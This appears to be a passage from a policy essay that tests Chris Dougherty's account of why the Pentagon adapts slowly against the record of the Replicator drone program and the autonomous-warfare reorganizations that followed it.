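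On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews to keep up with changes in AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* requires the Pentagon to ensure that the AI systems it adopts respect the chain of command. Dougherty would presumably want that too, but it doesn't settle how much a commander may delegate to a machine. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), said the order could signal a major change in policy. The deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

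## Why he thinks the Pentagon adapts slowly, and what has happened since

Dougherty's plan depends on the Pentagon changing its equipment, training and command habits within about ten years. Between 2019 and 2021 he gave several reasons to doubt that it would, most of them about how the Pentagon makes decisions. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, an attempt to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Because he gave his reasons before Replicator began, its results can be used to test them.

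### Buying before deciding how to fight

Dougherty's earliest complaint was that the Pentagon buys technology before anyone has agreed how to fight with it. In *Implementing the National Defense Strategy Demands Operational Concepts*, published in April 2019, he urged Congress to ask what a $750 billion budget request was for. An operational concept describes how commanders would position, move, inform and supply their forces to reach a political goal against a particular opponent. He thought the Pentagon had few real concepts and a lot of "conceptual vaporware", meaning thin slide decks.

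His model is AirLand Battle, a concept the Army developed with the Air Force late in the Cold War. The standard plan for stopping a larger Soviet force had been to retreat and use tactical nuclear weapons, largely on the territory of allies such as West Germany, which objected. AirLand Battle instead called for hitting Soviet reinforcements far behind the front with precise long-range weapons, which drew on the American lead in sensors and computing.

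Pentagon planners write detailed war plans for the forces that already exist. If the Navy had ten aircraft carriers, for example, the plan would use ten, and officials would cite the plan in the next budget as a reason to keep ten. A cheap drone that nobody has built yet wouldn't be in the plan, so nobody could cite the plan as a reason to buy it.

The services study alternatives, but Dougherty says they are reluctant to share results that contradict their official positions. In 2017 Pentagon leaders ended a process for comparing concepts and forces on a common basis, which left the services "grading their own homework". He wanted Congress to commission rival concepts from several independent organizations, looking seven to ten years ahead, and to withhold money if Pentagon leaders couldn't show how their purchases fit. An organization like CNAS might have won that work, so he had some interest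 in the remedy, but the circular reasoning he describes is a real problem.

### The memory of 1991

In October 2020, a US team used the Pentagon's new joint warfighting concept in a wargame. General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, later said it "failed miserably" and that the red team "ran rings around" the Americans. In *Confronting Chaos*, Dougherty (2021) thought the defeat was less worrying than Hyten's explanation, which was that the concept had assumed US forces would dominate information as they did in the 1991 Gulf War.

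Dougherty traces that assumption to the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Pentagon stopped designing its networks to survive Soviet attacks and built them for wars against weaker countries, which couldn't threaten satellites or do much jamming. He thinks American dominance in 1991 came from investment, an ideal opponent and luck, and that planners wrongly assumed they could repeat it. One lost wargame is weak evidence for this, and he acknowledges that American teams lose wargames all the time. But the result matches the CNAS games.

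He also contributed slightly to the confusion. He helped put "information advantage" into the 2018 strategy, by which he meant a temporary edge that forces must keep fighting for. The strategy never publicly defined the term. Without a definition, he says, the Pentagon "doubled down" on building new systems.

JADC2 was the main result, and the Air Force, Army and Navy each started their own project under it. Dougherty agreed that the old patchwork of networks needed replacing, but he thought the designers wanted more long-range data than they could count on even in peacetime. The new networks also have to work with old radios and allied equipment, since nobody can replace everything at once, which is why he wanted so many radio translators.

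His other criticism was that JADC2 neglected people and organization. A faster network doesn't help an officer who distrusts it or has no authority to act. Each service also defends its own way of commanding. Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act in 1986 to make the services fight together, but Dougherty says the law spread only "a layer of joint frosting on top of a service-dominated cake". In wargames, the air, naval and land headquarters often planned separately, and when communications failed, each one concentrated on its own battle.

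The budget process also slows adaptation. The Pentagon still plans its spending in five-year programs, using a system that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced in 1961. A unit that finds a better way to fight during an exercise may have to wait years for the equipment, so it has little reason to experiment.

### What he would change

Dougherty wanted the Pentagon to develop ideas in a repeating cycle of wargames, computer modeling and field trials. A wargame can suggest an idea, modeling can test whether the game's result was a fluke, and a field trial can show whether real people and equipment can carry it out. He also wanted central funds to reward services that came up with good ideas, so that a service wouldn't have to cut an established program to pay for a new one.

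He wanted units from different services to train together much earlier and then deploy together. Joint training usually came at the end of the process, too late to build the trust that mission command depends on. He also proposed permanent commands for China and Russia, each with its own joint units, because the Pentagon often runs operations through temporary headquarters whose staff may never have worked together.

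In *Want an Agile Pentagon?* (Defense One, 2021), Dougherty compared the Pentagon's planning to an outdated way of writing software. Developers used to collect every requirement before building a product, which might be obsolete by the time they delivered it. Now they release a basic version early and keep revising it with users. He wanted the Pentagon to issue "minimum viable strategies" early in an administration and revise its planning guidance every quarter, instead of spending a year on a strategy and leaving it unchanged for the next four. As examples of strategies that events had overtaken, he cited the 2001 defense review, which came out weeks after the September 11 attacks had upset its assumptions, and the 2014 review, which was outdated within months because of the rise of ISIS and Russia's first invasion of Ukraine.

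This works better for a strategy paper than for a drone. A software firm can send every user a correction overnight, but a factory needs parts, trained workers and steady orders. Quarterly changes could make its owners reluctant to invest, so he would have to keep orders fairly stable while the guidance changed.

The Pentagon later tried something close to his central fund. Kathleen Hicks, President Biden's deputy secretary of defense, and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter, described the process in *Move Fast and Scale* (June 2026). Proposed experiments competed for priority in the budget. Of the first 23 projects tested in the field, nine were mature enough to pass to the services for further development and production. That is a respectable rate, but it doesn't show how many of the nine reached units in large numbers.

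### Replicator's two years

Hicks announced Replicator on August 28, 2023, with the goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, in more than one domain (such as air, land or sea). She wanted to offset China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and troops, and to show the rest of the Pentagon how to buy things faster. The program cost about $1 billion over two years. It bought systems including the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it.

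The Pentagon has classified the number delivered, but it was probably in the hundreds by the deadline. The clearest statement comes from T.S. Allen, who ran the program's first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. At Brookings' August 2025 panel *Replicator and Beyond*, he said his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left a couple of months earlier and had "thousands more on contract".

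There is less evidence for this figure than the number of reports repeating it suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes it to one former official, and Responsible Statecraft then cites the Research Service to dispute the Pentagon's claims of success. But DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) attributes similar accounts to several current and former officials, and the Pentagon offered no higher figure when asked.

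In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported some of the reasons for the shortfall. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity. In tests in California, drones failed to launch, uncrewed boats had steering failures and object-recognition software made errors, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian news site that summarized the report. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could coordinate large numbers of drones from different companies. Another summary, UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons*, adds that the military had trouble working out how to use some of the systems in the field.

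Hicks and Sherman say Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025. They don't know whether it met the August deadline, but suggest it may have reached its goal since. Their stronger argument is that Replicator sped up the process. Confirming what commanders need and choosing systems to meet that need normally takes one to two years, because each office waits for the previous one to sign. Replicator's staff brought those offices together on a secure call and approved the first systems in under four months. By November 2024, more than 30 companies had won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors.

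Hicks and Sherman are defending their own program, and the secrecy they chose makes their account hard to check. Some members of Congress complained that they couldn't get basic information about the program. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst and former Pentagon official, had told a House hearing in October 2023 that the acquisition system couldn't meet such a timetable except in very limited circumstances, outside its normal rules. He was right about the schedule, though the fast approvals suggest he was too pessimistic about the paperwork.

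Allen illustrates what Replicator did achieve with the example of an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over. The program supplied some, and within a year he found they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought the Army needed roughly ten times what Replicator had delivered.

### What replaced it

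In late 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. A separate task force had already taken over Replicator's second phase, which focused on defenses against small drones.

More reorganization followed in 2026. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had created a single manager for uncrewed systems. In a speech on September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would both buy and use drones, and new career paths for drone operators (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command doesn't exist yet, but a November 30 memo calls for the Pentagon to nominate its commander by January 7 and for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal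 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The planned quantities are now much larger. The Drone Dominance Program picks suppliers through contests called Gauntlets. After the second one, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Hegseth wants $50 billion from Congress for autonomous and robotic systems, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. That is about 50 times what Replicator cost.

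These figures can mislead. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East that year, but Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones. The rest included over 1,300 attack drones and over 100 uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles. The winners of the first Gauntlet were supplying small drones of a type that pilots usually steer by live video. These drones may be useful on a beach in Taiwan, but they have short ranges and most rely on the kind of link that Dougherty expects China to jam.

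### Which of his causes hold up

Replicator partly supports his complaint about concepts. If the military didn't know how to use some of the systems it bought, it bought them before working out a concept for them. The Navy didn't set up a center to work out how it will use uncrewed systems until September 2026, three years after Replicator began (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). But Hicks and Sherman say the program grew out of the joint warfighting concept and requests from the Pacific command, so it started with some idea of how to fight.

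There is also a good case for buying some equipment first. David Berger, a former Marine Corps commandant who joined Allen on the panel, wanted to give troops a "60% solution" and let them find out what works. The Army brigade did roughly that. Dougherty's advice to release a basic version and revise it is similar, so his 2021 article is a better guide to small drones than his 2019 brief. The brief makes more sense for a ship or a bomber, which the Pentagon can't replace after a year of experiments.

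His point about the services also has support. As defense secretary, Robert Gates struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that drones were part of their future. The Navy turned a planned carrier-based strike and surveillance drone into a refueling tanker, a change many people attributed to cultural resistance. At Replicator's first senior meeting, one service leader wanted a definition of "attritable" that wouldn't threaten the service's other plans. However, according to The Defense Post's *Pentagon’s Plan to Field AI-Powered Drones on the Battlefield Hits Snags*, some of those involved blamed Replicator's delays on services that had pushed systems before they were ready, which is a different problem from resisting drones.

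Hicks left the services in charge of buying because she thought reforms run from the center don't last. The Autonomous Warfare Command takes the opposite approach, which may overcome resistance in the services. But it organizes people around a type of machine, whereas Dougherty's proposed commands would have organized them around an opponent. Under the new command, a Navy officer and an Army officer could still arrive in the Pacific without having trained together.

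Late budgets caused more trouble than the five-year programs Dougherty criticized. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which largely froze spending in its old categories. Hicks's team had to find money in underspent accounts. The delays also count against Dougherty's 2019 proposal that Congress withhold funds until the Pentagon explains itself, since withholding funds can set a new program back by months. Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator, said on the Brookings panel that Hicks had considered culture a bigger problem than budgets or legal authority.

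The software trouble resembles the problem Dougherty warned about in connecting new networks to old equipment, but it involved getting new drones to work with each other. Replicator offers little evidence of nostalgia for 1991. Its planners assumed that China had the advantage in numbers, and they paid for communications meant to survive in heavily contested areas.

The biggest gap in his diagnosis is manufacturing. Better concepts and more cooperative services wouldn't have produced the motors and batteries that American drone makers lacked. DJI, a Chinese company, controlled nearly all of the market in small commercial drones and many of their parts, so American firms had few suppliers. In August, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that shortages had slowed deliveries from the first Gauntlet's winners. A month earlier,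 the official responsible for building up the industry said it was still in its earliest and hardest phase, with output a fraction of Ukraine's, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). The government was also tightening its rules on American-made parts, which should make the supply safer in the long run but harder to expand quickly.

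The Pentagon can move quickly during a war. In 2007 Gates ordered thousands of mine-resistant trucks for Iraq although, by his account, no senior official supported him, and troops in them suffered about 75 percent fewer casualties than those in Humvees. A former manager of that program said it had constant support from the top and an almost unlimited budget, which most programs never get. The 2026 Middle East deliveries also came in a year when the United States was at war. But Dougherty expects China to try to win within weeks, before rush orders placed after the first attack could make much difference.
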